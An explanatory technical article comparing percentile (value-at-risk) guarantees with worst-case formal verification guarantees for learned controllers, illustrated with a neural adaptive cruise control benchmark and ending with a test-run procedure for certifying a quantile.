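# Verifying a percentile of performance versus verifying the worst case of a learned controller

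## Learned controllers, cost and the two kinds of guarantee

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that turns measurements of a physical system into control actions and gets its settings from data or trial and error. Researchers have trained such controllers to keep a car in its lane, hold a quadrotor at a set height and advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft. Using one where a failure could hurt people requires a claim about its behaviour that others can check. Two kinds of claim are common. A percentile guarantee is a claim that the controller will perform acceptably in at least a stated share of uses, say 99 percent. A worst-case guarantee is a claim that it will perform acceptably in every use within a stated set of conditions.

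Engineers can often tell how a hand-designed controller will behave by inspecting it, but they cannot do this with a large network's weights. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, add that networks tend to perform poorly in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and that small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs can produce badly wrong outputs.

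### The closed loop, a run and its cost

Sensors measure the state of the system (positions, speeds, angles), the controller computes an action, the action changes the state, and the sensors then measure the new state. The controller and the physical system together form the closed loop. In ARCH-COMP, a friendly yearly competition between verification tools, the physical system is modelled by the differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the output of the controller, a neural network. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the network samples the state at fixed intervals and its output stays constant until the next sample.

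The loop matters because whether an action is safe depends on what the system does next. Gentle braking is fine when the car ahead is far away but can be fatal when it is close, and a slightly late response changes every later measurement. Some tools check only which outputs the network gives for which inputs. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, call this open-loop analysis and point out that it cannot by itself show that the whole system is safe, because it leaves out the physics. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) likewise says that a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) must be verified together with its environment, over time.

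A run is one execution of the closed loop from start to finish. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023), a run begins in a random state X₀. At each step t, the controller produces an action Uₜ. The next state Xₜ₊₁ depends on Xₜ and Uₜ, and possibly on additional randomness. The run ends after T steps, where T is called the horizon.

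The cost J scores a whole run with a single number, and higher is worse. Vincent and colleagues mostly sum a cost over the steps of the run, such as the energy used, but they also consider a J that is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. For a safety requirement, a natural cost is the largest violation during the run, and for a requirement to reach a goal, it can be the smallest distance from the goal.

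In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "between 5 and 25 seconds, always stay at least 1 m from region D". They score a run by its robustness, which is how far the run could shift at every moment before breaking the requirement. Higher robustness is better, so its negative serves as a cost.

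After training, a network normally returns the same action for the same measurement, but the cost still varies from run to run. A car may start nearer or farther away, the wind may gust, or the object in a robot's hand may be heavier. Each of these changes the states the system passes through, and therefore the cost. In one set of experiments by Vincent and colleagues, the simulated robots followed deterministic physics and only the starting state was uncertain, but this was enough to make the cost random. They therefore treat a simulator as "an elaborate random number generator" that returns one cost per run.

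### The running example: following a car that brakes

In the adaptive cruise control benchmark in the report by Sasaki and colleagues, a neural network controls a car that is following another in a single lane. Both cars are driving safely when the lead car begins to brake. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it computes an acceleration command from five numbers: the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 s), the follower's speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference between the two cars' speeds.

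The cars respond with a lag. If a is a car's actual acceleration, u the command and v the speed, then da/dt = −2a + 2u − 0.0001v². The last term stands for air drag. The other two pull the actual acceleration towards the command, closing about 63 percent of the difference in half a second. The lead car obeys the same equation under a constant command of −2 m/s². The run may start anywhere in these ranges:

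| Quantity at the start | Range |
|---|---|
| Position of the lead car | 90 to 110 m |
| Speed of the lead car | 32 to 32.2 m/s |
| Position of the follower | 10 to 11 m |
| Speed of the follower | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Acceleration of both cars | 0 |

For 5 seconds the gap must stay at least 10 m plus 1.4 s times the follower's speed. At 30 m/s that comes to 52 m, while the starting gap lies between 79 and 100 m. With D(t) for the gap and v(t) for the follower's speed at time t, the cost of a run is its largest shortfall from the safe gap:

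J = the maximum, over 0 ≤ t ≤ 5, of 10 + 1.4·v(t) − D(t)

A cost of 3 means the gap was 3 m too short at the worst moment, while a cost of −20 means the follower always had at least 20 m to spare. The threshold, the largest acceptable cost, is therefore 0.

This test is mild because, under the benchmark's equations, a follower that held its speed would finish with about 15 m to spare even from the worst start. A verifier still has to prove that the network does not do much worse than that from any of the infinitely many starts in the table. All four tools in the 2026 competition did so, though immrax checked a variant in which the network's output changes continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds.

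### Quantile, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

A random cost needs a summary before anyone can set a limit on it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the cruise controller could meet only ten situations, all equally likely, and that these were the costs in metres, from best to worst:

−31, −28, −26, −25, −22, −20, −17, −12, −4, 6

The mean is −17.9 m, which looks comfortable, yet one run in ten breaks the requirement.

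The τ-quantile is the smallest value that at least a share τ of the runs do not exceed. Eight of the ten costs are −12 or lower, so the 0.8-quantile is −12; the 0.9-quantile is −4. In finance, and now in robotics, this number goes by the name of value-at-risk, or VaR. In symbols,

VaR_τ(J) = the smallest y for which Pr[J ≤ y] ≥ τ

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst 1 − τ share of runs. At τ = 0.8 that share is the last two runs, with costs −4 and 6, so CVaR is 1. At τ = 0.9 only the last run remains, and CVaR is 6. The boundary can also fall inside a run's share of the probability. At τ = 0.85 the worst 15 percent consists of the whole of the last run (10 percent) and half of the one before it (5 percent), and the average is (0.10 × 6 + 0.05 × −4) / 0.15, or about 2.7. The definition that Vincent and colleagues use, the average of VaR over all levels from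 τ up to 1, covers such cases without special treatment:

CVaR_τ(J) = 1/(1 − τ) × the integral of VaR_γ(J) over γ from τ to 1

If the last cost were 60 m instead of 6 m, VaR at 0.9 would still be −4, while CVaR at 0.9 would rise from 6 to 60. At τ = 0, CVaR is the mean. Lindemann and colleagues used both measures to compare four neural lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA and pick the least risky. Some papers label the same quantities by the size of the tail, ε = 1 − τ, so what one paper calls VaR at 0.05 may be VaR at 0.95 in another.

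### The two guarantees in symbols

Let z be everything about a run that the controller does not determine: the starting state, the disturbances and the environment. With the controller fixed, each z leads to one run and one cost, J(z). Let c be the threshold.

A percentile guarantee has the form

Pr[J(z) ≤ c] ≥ τ, where z follows the distribution P

P is the operating distribution, which assigns probabilities to the conditions of use, and τ is the share of runs that must be acceptable. Vincent and colleagues show that the guarantee is equivalent to VaR_τ(J) ≤ c, hence the name "percentile". In the invented list, with c = 0, the guarantee holds for τ = 0.9, where VaR is −4, but fails for τ = 0.95, where VaR is 6.

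Someone has to supply P for the real cruise controller. The benchmark gives ranges but no probabilities, so an engineer might assume that every start in the table is equally likely, or fit a distribution to recorded traffic. These two choices lead to different claims. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that conclusions from simulation tests depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent the real ones.

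Even with P settled, nobody can usually compute the probability exactly. Engineers carry out n test runs and calculate from the costs an upper bound B on the VaR. An unlucky batch of runs can make B too low, and this is where the second probability comes in:

Pr[VaR_τ(J) ≤ B] ≥ 1 − δ, over the random choice of the n test runs

The controller passes if B is at most c. The procedure gives a wrong bound with probability at most δ, and 1 − δ is the confidence. With τ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the claim for a controller that passes is that at least 99 percent of runs under the operating distribution will keep the safe gap. The 5 percent is the maximum share of possible test batches, not of future drives, for which the method would give a false bound. The 95 percent confidence is not the probability that this particular controller is safe, which would depend on what one believed about it before the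 test.

A worst-case guarantee has the form

J(z) ≤ c for every z in S

S is the covered set. The claim allows no exceptions, so it has no τ, and a condition is either in S or outside it, so the claim needs no distribution. In a conventional proof, a tool uses equations for the system to compute a set that contains every state the closed loop can enter, then checks that the whole set is acceptable, so the claim has no δ either.

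For the cruise controller, S consists of the starts in the table and the stated behaviour of the lead car. In other benchmarks it also contains disturbances. The unicycle problem in the report by Sasaki and colleagues includes an error term that may take any value between −0.0001 and 0.0001, and in the aircraft problem the pilot may respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations. A worst-case claim has to hold for every combination of these choices over time.

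*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) expresses the worst-case guarantee in terms of states instead of costs. The guarantee holds if, for every starting state s₀ in S₀ and every step t up to the horizon n, the state sₜ lies in the safe set. When the cost of a run is its worst violation, the two forms are equivalent, because the cost is at most zero exactly when there is no violation at any step.

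Both kinds of guarantee can be limited to a time horizon. The cruise control claim covers only the first 5 seconds of braking. Teuber and colleagues object to such limits, arguing that a cruise controller's safety should not depend on the length of the trip, and they prove some claims with no time limit. A percentile guarantee, however, needs a run that ends, because a test has to finish before anyone can score it.

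### Why training results support neither guarantee

Training results are usually reported as an average reward. An average does not determine a quantile, as the invented list shows, let alone a maximum. König and colleagues tested how much average reward and worst-case performance can differ on CartPole, a standard task where a cart must keep a pole upright. The reward matches the safety requirement exactly, because the controller earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. They took six decision-tree controllers (chains of yes-or-no comparisons) with near-perfect average rewards and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps. They could not prove any of them safe for that long, and for one the proof covered only 27 steps. Their method can reject a safe controller, but they found failing runs for two of the six. One of those two failed from 12 of 100 million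 sampled starts. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

Training runs are also poor evidence for a percentile, even when the designers record every cost and not only the average. The controller changes throughout training, so most runs come from earlier versions. Designers also often keep the version with the best score, which favours lucky versions. Vincent and colleagues require independent test runs from the same distribution, and they show that choosing the best of several candidates requires an extra statistical correction.

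Training conditions may also differ from those of use. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, trained a network to follow other cars in a highway simulator whose traffic seldom brakes hard. The network did well there, but it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when they made the car in front perform an emergency stop and gave the follower only the weakest braking that the specification allows. A percentile claim based on the simulator's ordinary traffic could have been correct for that traffic but useless for emergency stops with weak braking.

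They then trained a second network in harsher traffic, where each car had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop at every control step. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car. Fresh runs of this kind can support a percentile claim about the mix of starting conditions and traffic that produced them. A worst-case claim was not possible because verification found 11,059 input regions in which the network chose an unsafe action, and simulations from representative points in those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. A few dozen of these may have been artefacts of the simulator's coarse time steps, since a crash occurred from the same points even under full braking, but in almost all cases the network's crash remained when Prebet and colleagues used finer steps.

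Teuber and colleagues had found the same pattern in a network that steered a Zeppelin through random wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because of gusts that had rarely occurred in training. In the 2026 competition, the tools also showed that a double-pendulum controller named "more robust" is unsafe. The pendulum leaves its permitted range when both angles and both angular speeds start at the highest values in the starting set.

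## Which failures each guarantee rules out

A controller can fail every day and still meet a percentile guarantee, but a worst-case guarantee is false if one run it covers fails. How much this difference matters depends on the kind of failure.

### Why the worst-case guarantee is stronger

If J(z) ≤ c for every z in the covered set S, and S contains everything the operating distribution P can produce, then every run from P meets the threshold and Pr[J(z) ≤ c] = 1. One proof therefore gives the percentile guarantee for every τ, without any test runs. It also shows that the mean and every CVaR of J are at most c, because each is an average of values no larger than c.

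A smaller covered set gives a weaker version of the same result. If conditions from P fall inside S with probability p, then at least a fraction p of runs meet the threshold. For example, if a proof covers every way of braking used by 97 percent of lead cars, the cruise controller has a percentile guarantee at τ = 0.97. Its true success rate may be higher, because it may also meet the threshold with some of the other 3 percent.

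A percentile guarantee does not imply a worst-case guarantee. It limits the probability of failure to 1 − τ but does not otherwise restrict the conditions in which the controller fails. In the cruise control benchmark, for example, a network could fail exactly when the lead car starts between 90 and 90.2 m. Those starts make up 1 percent of the 20 m range, so if all starts are equally likely, the guarantee at τ = 0.99 is true and the worst-case guarantee is false. The failing region can also span a substantial part of every range. The benchmark varies four quantities, and a box that spans 31 percent of each range contains only 0.31⁴, or about 0.9 percent, of the starts.

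Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, express this as a limit on volume. If a controller has a percentile guarantee at level τ over uniformly random conditions, the failing conditions, each weighted by its probability of producing a failure, fill at most a share ε = 1 − τ of the space. In one trial, three simulated wheeled robots had 30 seconds to reach their goals while staying at least 0.15 m apart. The researchers sought a guarantee for 97.25 percent of runs, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false bound. All 500 test runs succeeded, the worst with a robustness of only 0.0103. When they repeated the exercise 50 times with fresh runs, the lowest robustness was −2.26, a clear failure. The original guarantee was still correct, because it allowed failures in up to 2.75 percent of runs.

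Even τ = 1 does not quite give a worst-case guarantee. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) note in their survey of risk measures, *Risk-Aware Robotics*, that as the tail share 1 − τ shrinks to zero, the tail of the cost distribution approaches its essential supremum, the smallest value that the cost exceeds with probability zero. An event of probability zero can still be possible. If a network failed only when the lead car started at exactly 95 m, a smooth distribution would give that start probability zero. The failure would hardly matter in random traffic, but someone who could choose the starting position could cause it at will.

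### Between the average and the worst case

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, treat the average and the worst case as two extremes. They doubt that a passenger would be content to hear that a car does not crash on average, but they also write that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". *Risk-Aware Robotics* gives a similar example of a rescue robot in a collapsed building. The robot may find no acceptable path through the rubble if it plans for the worst case, but planning for the average may lead it to take a path that ends the mission.

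A percentile lies between these extremes, and τ sets how close it comes to the worst case. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) call such risk measures a "tuning knob" in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. In the invented list of ten cruise control costs, the quantile rises from −22 at τ = 0.5 to the worst cost in the list once τ is above 0.9.

"Between" describes how strict the claim is, not always the size of the number. As Vincent and colleagues point out, the quantile can be lower than the mean. If 99 equally likely runs have a cost of 0 and the hundredth has a cost of 1,000, the mean is 10 but the 0.99-quantile is 0. CVaR is never lower than either. If the cost is instead 1 for failure and 0 for success, the mean is the probability of failure, so limiting the mean to 0.01 is the same as requiring success in 99 percent of runs.

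### Common and rare failures

If a cruise controller breaks the safe gap in one run out of five, both guarantees are false. Ordinary testing can expose this fault, because 50 independent runs have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of missing it.

A controller that fails in one run out of 10,000 satisfies the guarantee at both τ = 0.99 and τ = 0.9999. Knowing only that the 99 percent guarantee holds is not enough to distinguish this controller from one that fails a hundred times as often. A worst-case guarantee would be false for both, as long as the failing conditions lie in the covered set.

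Raising τ lowers the permitted failure rate, though never to zero, and requires more test runs. The CartPole controller that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts would, at that rate, satisfy a percentile guarantee at τ = 0.999999. That may be more than adequate for a cart on a track, but for a vehicle it depends on how bad the failures are, how often the vehicle runs and who decides the conditions.

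### Losses beyond the percentile

Two hypothetical cruise controllers, A and B, each have a 0.99-quantile cost of −5, so 99 percent of runs keep at least 5 m more than the safe gap. In the remaining 1 percent, A lets the gap fall half a metre short, a cost of 0.5. B has a cost of 52 in those runs, which at 30 m/s means that the gap has closed completely and the cars have collided. Both controllers have the same VaR and pass at τ = 0.99 with a threshold of 0, but CVaR at the same level is 0.5 for A and 52 for B.

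Choosing a controller by its VaR can therefore go badly wrong. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with two controllers, π and π′, and three possible disturbances:

| | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 2 | Disturbance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cost of π | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of π′ | 1 | 1.99 | 10,000,000,000 |

At τ = 0.7, VaR is 2 for π and 1.99 for π′, so a designer who minimises VaR picks π′ and accepts a one-in-five chance of an enormous loss. Minimising CVaR reverses the choice, since CVaR is about 2.7 for π and 6.7 billion for π′. Majumdar and Pavone mention that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk in 2014.

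A limit on the probability of failure can be acceptable when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the controller hits an obstacle. This works best when all failures are about equally bad. A scrape at walking pace and a crash at motorway speed both count as collisions, but most people would consider the crash much worse.

VaR is easier to bound from test runs than the mean or CVaR because it does not reflect how severe the worst runs are. Vincent and colleagues show that test runs can give an upper bound on VaR with no assumption about how large the cost might get. For the mean and CVaR, they need such an assumption, for instance a known maximum cost. Without it, a tiny probability of a huge cost could push the true mean or CVaR above any bound computed from the test runs, and those runs would probably contain no sign of it.

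A worst-case guarantee limits severity directly. With the threshold at 1 m, it could hold for controller A but not for controller B. It doesn't account for how often failures occur. A controller fails whether it collides in one run in a billion or one run in ten, and the worst cost may be the same in both cases. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) raises this objection to methods that enforce safety under every sampled disturbance. These methods give rare disturbances as much weight as likely ones, which can make the certificate needlessly restrictive.

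The VaR of a combined cost can also exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. Suppose each of two robots independently has a 0.9 percent chance per day of causing 100 dollars of damage. Each robot's VaR at τ = 0.99 is zero, but the chance that at least one of them causes damage is about 1.8 percent, so the VaR of their combined cost is 100 dollars. *Risk-Aware Robotics* and Majumdar and Pavone both criticize VaR for this property, which means that it is not subadditive. A worst-case limit does not have this problem, because if neither robot can cause damage, the pair cannot either.

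### Repeated exposure

A percentile guarantee limits how often a controller fails per run, but it does not rule out failures over many runs. If a controller fails in 1 percent of runs, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. A fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day with this controller will have about 100 failures a day, even though the controller satisfies a percentile guarantee at τ = 0.99.

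| Independent runs | Chance of at least one failure, at 1% per run | Chance of at least one failure, at 0.01% per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.999% | 63% |

The average of 100 failures a day holds even if the runs are not independent, but the 63 percent figure requires independence. In an extreme case, 100 cars in one city share the same weather and either all fail or all succeed. The chance of at least one failure is then only 1 percent, but when one car fails, all 100 do. Without knowing how runs depend on each other, an engineer can still say that the chance of at least one failure is at most the number of runs times the failure rate per run, which is 1 percent for 100 runs at 0.01 percent each.

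The probability of failure also accumulates within a run when a guarantee applies to a single step. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees* bounds the probability of an unsafe step by ε and concludes that the system stays safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. A cruise controller that acts every 0.1 seconds takes 50 steps in 5 seconds, so with ε = 0.001 the guaranteed probability of a safe run is 95 percent. Over an hour, or 36,000 steps, it is practically zero. A guarantee of 99.9 percent safety per step is therefore much weaker than the same percentage for a whole run or a year of service.

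Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, work in the opposite direction. They begin with the failure probability ε that is acceptable over N steps and calculate how much each step may contribute:

δ_step ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N)

A run has at most a 1 percent chance of failure if the failure probability per step is no more than about 1 in 5,000 for a 50-step run, or about 1 in 3.6 million for an hour-long run. The same formula applies to a series of runs. A fleet operator who wants a 99 percent chance of completing a day's 10,000 independent runs without a failure needs a failure rate of about one in a million per run.

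Under a worst-case guarantee, the ten-thousandth run is as safe as the first, provided that it also starts in the covered set and the system has not changed, for example through worn brakes.

### Failures concentrated in one condition

Suppose a car makes 0.5 percent of its runs at night in the rain, always fails in those runs, and never fails otherwise. Its success rate is 99.5 percent, so the guarantee at τ = 0.99 is true even though the car fails every time it drives on a rainy night.

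If a condition makes up a share w of all runs, a percentile guarantee at level τ limits the failure rate within that condition to (1 − τ)/w. At τ = 0.99, the failure rate can reach 2 percent in a condition that makes up half of all runs and 20 percent in one that makes up 5 percent. When w is 1 percent or less, the limit is 100 percent, so the guarantee doesn't protect the people in that condition. Failures also cluster. In the night-rain case, a fleet with 10,000 runs a day would average 50 failures a day, with none on dry days and far more than 50 on wet ones.

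Waymo's robotaxis have had this kind of difficulty with stopped school buses. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into cars that had passed buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, sometimes after slowing or stopping. Most of the incidents took place after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the software on all affected vehicles. In *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, St-Pierre (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. These 25 violations do not establish a failure rate, which would also require the number of stopped buses the cars met. They would barely change an overall success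 rate across all the trips of nearly 3,000 cars, but the regulator is investigating them because they happen around stopped school buses.

One remedy is to state a separate percentile guarantee for each important condition, such as one covering 99 percent of runs in night rain. This helps only with conditions that someone thought to separate. A worst-case guarantee doesn't require separating them, because it holds for every condition in the covered set, however rare. To cover night rain, the set must include it and the model must correctly describe its effects on the tyres and sensors.

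### Conditions chosen by an opponent

A percentile guarantee depends on conditions arising with the probabilities in P, but an opponent can choose the conditions. Someone who can set the CartPole cart's starting position and knows one of the 12 failing starts can make the controller fail every time, even though random starts almost never produce a failure. Go programs that could beat nearly any human have lost this way to opponents trained to exploit them. A driver who wants to stage an accident for the insurance money may look for the kind of braking that an automated follower handles worst.

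The usual defence against deliberate changes to an image is to train the classifier on the worst change within a set, which can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, 2022) instead trains the classifier to withstand most changes in the set, and reports a better balance between average and worst-case performance with much less computation. This is a sensible tradeoff for random disturbances, but an opponent would look for the changes the classifier does not withstand.

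A worst-case guarantee covers everything the opponent can do within S. It holds even if he watches the controller and adapts, because his choices over a run still form one of the disturbance sequences the proof covers. To get around the guarantee, he has to do something outside S.

### Conditions outside the model

In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car brakes so mildly, under a command of −2 m/s², that even a follower that held its speed would keep the safe gap. If the command were −4 m/s², the same follower would end up about 6 m short of the safe gap from the worst start. Neither the benchmark proofs nor a percentile guarantee from simulated runs with the milder command would show what the network would do under the harder braking, because neither covers it.

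Both guarantees can also fail if the equations or the simulator are wrong, even when the list of conditions is complete. Cleaveland and colleagues study neural networks that use laser-scanner distance measurements to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car down a corridor. They note that controllers verified as safe in simulation can still perform poorly on the real car.

### A wrong requirement

A controller can satisfy its requirement and still behave dangerously, because requirements leave things out. The benchmark's requirement applies for only 5 seconds, so a worst-case guarantee would hold even for the follower that never reacts to the lead car. If the lead car kept braking, the follower, from the worst start, would come closer than the safe gap less than two seconds after the test ended and hit the lead car about three and a half seconds after that.

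A longer time limit would fix this fault but not others. The cost measures only the gap ahead, so a car that stopped in its lane would have a low cost while endangering the traffic behind it. Neither more test runs nor a stronger proof can reveal the problem, because both only check the controller against the cost function. Someone has to examine the requirement itself, for instance by watching low-cost runs and checking whether the car drives well.

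### When no controller can have a worst-case guarantee

Engineers often model wind, sensor errors and uneven ground as Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. Gaussian noise has no maximum value, although very large values are extremely unlikely.

If unbounded noise changes the state at every step and the safe set is bounded, a large enough disturbance can carry the state out of the safe set in a single step, whatever action the controller chooses. No controller, learned or hand-designed, can therefore pass a worst-case check. Teuwen and colleagues conclude that keeping the state safe with certainty is "not an achievable goal for general unbounded noise". They allow for exceptions, such as a system in which the noise is unbounded but its effect is bounded. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) likewise drops the requirement to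 stay in the safe set for all time, and instead limits the probability of leaving it within K steps.

The time limit is essential because a system under unbounded disturbances leaves any bounded set with probability 1 if it runs forever, since a large enough disturbance eventually arrives (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*). *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) calls this probability "trivially 1". Suppose that only a gust more than five standard deviations above the mean is fatal. The chance of such a gust is 1 in 3.5 million at each step. With ten steps a second, it is about 1 percent over an hour and more than 99.99 percent over a thousand hours.

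It is still possible to bound the probability of failure over a finite time. Cosner and colleagues derive such a bound from a safety margin h(x), which is zero or more inside the safe set, negative outside it and never larger than some maximum M. In the simplest case, the controller keeps the expected margin at the next step to at least α times the current margin, where α is a little below 1. If the system starts with the full margin M, the probability that it leaves the safe set within K steps is then at most 1 − αᴷ. With α = 0.999, this bound is 9.5 percent for 100 steps and 63 percent for 1,000. The true probability may be much lower, but Teuwen and colleagues warn that such conservative bounds can become meaningless over long horizons.

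### How a bound on the disturbance carries the risk

Real gusts have a maximum, even if nobody knows exactly what it is. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) notes that people commonly use Gaussian distributions for quantities they know are bounded. An engineer may therefore cut the noise off at some value and prove safety for all noise below it. *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) cuts the noise off at a chosen number of standard deviations before calculating the reachable set.

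The result has the form of a worst-case guarantee, but the risk has moved into the choice of cut-off. If the noise really is Gaussian, with one independent value per step, these are the chances that at least one value falls outside the assumed range:

| Cut-off, in standard deviations either side of the mean | 50 steps (5 seconds) | 36,000 steps (1 hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.6% | practically 100% |
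| 4 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 2% |
| 6 | 0.00001% | 0.007% |

A proof with the cut-off at 3 guarantees success in only 87.4 percent of 5-second runs, even though it covers every disturbance in its model. A wider range excludes less of the risk, but the controller must then withstand larger disturbances, and a proof may no longer exist.

*A General Safety Framework* learns a Gaussian model of the disturbance from data and uses it to construct a box that contains the disturbance with probability q. The worst-case analysis covers the whole box, so the safety condition it establishes holds in the real system with probability at least q. The probability may be higher because some disturbances outside the box do no harm.

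Cutting off each disturbance separately can be overly conservative, since large disturbances in opposite directions partly cancel out. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, instead bound the combined effect of the noise over a whole run. They compare each noisy run with a noise-free run from the same start, and calculate a distance within which the two stay at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. (Here δ is a failure probability, unrelated to the confidence of a test.) This distance defines a tube around the noise-free run. They shrink the safe set by the same distance and check that every noise-free run stays inside the smaller set. If they all do, the noisy system is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

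In the cruise control example, suppose the noise raises the cost by more than 3 m in only 0.1 percent of runs, whatever the start. A proof that the noise-free cost never exceeds −3 would then guarantee the safe gap in 99.9 percent of noisy runs. The proof covers the noise-free worst case, so the only remaining risk is that noise exceeds the 3 m allowance. Liu and colleagues show that the width of their tube grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted failure probability. Making δ ten times smaller therefore adds a roughly fixed amount to the allowance instead of multiplying it.

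### Failure types under the two guarantees

The table applies when both guarantees are true, so it leaves out the probability δ that a percentile bound based on test runs is false. "Limited in frequency" means that such failures occur in at most a fraction 1 − τ of runs from the operating distribution.

| Type of failure | Percentile guarantee | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Common: more than a share 1 − τ of runs, from conditions in the covered set | ruled out | ruled out |
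| Rare: at most a share 1 − τ of runs, from conditions in the covered set | limited in frequency | ruled out |
| Very large loss beyond the percentile, from conditions in the covered set | limited in frequency | ruled out |
| At least one failure over many runs, all within the covered set | limited in frequency | ruled out |
| Concentrated in one condition that the covered set includes | limited in frequency | ruled out |
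| Conditions chosen by an opponent within the covered set | not addressed | ruled out |
| Random disturbance beyond the bound in the proof but included in the operating distribution | limited in frequency | not addressed |
| Conditions outside both the operating distribution and the covered set | not addressed | not addressed |
| Harm that the requirement leaves out | not addressed | not addressed |

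## Certifying a percentile from test runs

An engineer can establish a percentile guarantee by running the closed loop many times, sorting the costs and reading off one of the highest, chosen by a short calculation.

### The procedure

Vincent and colleagues give a rule that works for any controller and any simulator:

1. Before testing, fix the share τ, the error rate δ, the threshold c, the operating distribution P and the number of runs n.
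2. Draw n independent sets of conditions from P, carry out one run for each and record its cost.
3. Sort the costs from lowest to highest. The k-th cost in this order, J(k), is the k-th order statistic.
4. Find the smallest k for which Bin(k − 1; n, τ) ≥ 1 − δ. Here Bin(k − 1; n, τ) is the probability of at most k − 1 successes in n independent trials, each with success probability τ.
5. Use J(k) as the upper bound on VaR. The controller passes if J(k) ≤ c.

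The cruise control benchmark doesn't need this test, because verifiers have proved the network safe from every start in the table. Suppose instead that the same network follows lead cars whose braking is drawn from a distribution fitted to recorded traffic, and that some of them brake hard. The engineers want τ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. They need at least 459 runs, and with exactly 459 the rule gives k = 459, so the bound is the highest cost they observe. If that cost is −1.8 (an invented figure, like the others in this example), they can claim with 99 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of runs keep 1.8 m or more beyond the safe gap. If any of the 459 costs is above 0, the controller does not pass.

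With 1,000 runs, the rule gives k = 998, so the bound is the third-highest cost. Say the five highest costs are 2.1, 0.4, −0.7, −1.3 and −1.9. The bound is then −0.7, and the controller passes even though it broke the safe gap twice. The fourth-highest cost would have been a valid bound with a probability of only 98.993 percent, short of the required 99. With 1,001 runs, the engineers could have used the fourth-highest cost.

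### Why the rule works

Let q be the true VaR. By the definition of a quantile, a single run costs less than q with probability at most τ. The bound J(k) is too low only if at least k of the n costs lie below q, so it is correct whenever k − 1 or fewer do. The number of costs below q behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability at most τ. Therefore

Pr[VaR_τ(J) ≤ J(k)] ≥ Bin(k − 1; n, τ)

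Any k that makes the right-hand side at least 1 − δ gives a valid bound, and the smallest such k gives the lowest bound. This holds whatever the shape of the cost distribution. The inequality is an equality when the distribution is continuous, but if many runs can have exactly the same cost, the bound may be correct with a higher probability than the right-hand side.

The most cautious choice is J(n), the highest cost of all. It is too low only if all n costs fall below q, which happens with probability at most τⁿ. A suitable k therefore exists only if τⁿ ≤ δ, or

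n ≥ ln δ / ln τ, rounded up

For τ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is 4.605 / 0.01005 = 458.2, which rounds up to 459 runs. For τ = 0.999 and the same δ, it is 4,603 runs.

### What more runs buy

At the minimum number of runs, a single failure is enough to sink the controller. A longer test can tolerate a few. These are the numbers of runs needed at δ = 0.01:

| Failures allowed | τ = 0.99 | τ = 0.999 |
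|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 4,603 |
| 1 | 662 | 6,636 |
| 2 | 838 | 8,403 |
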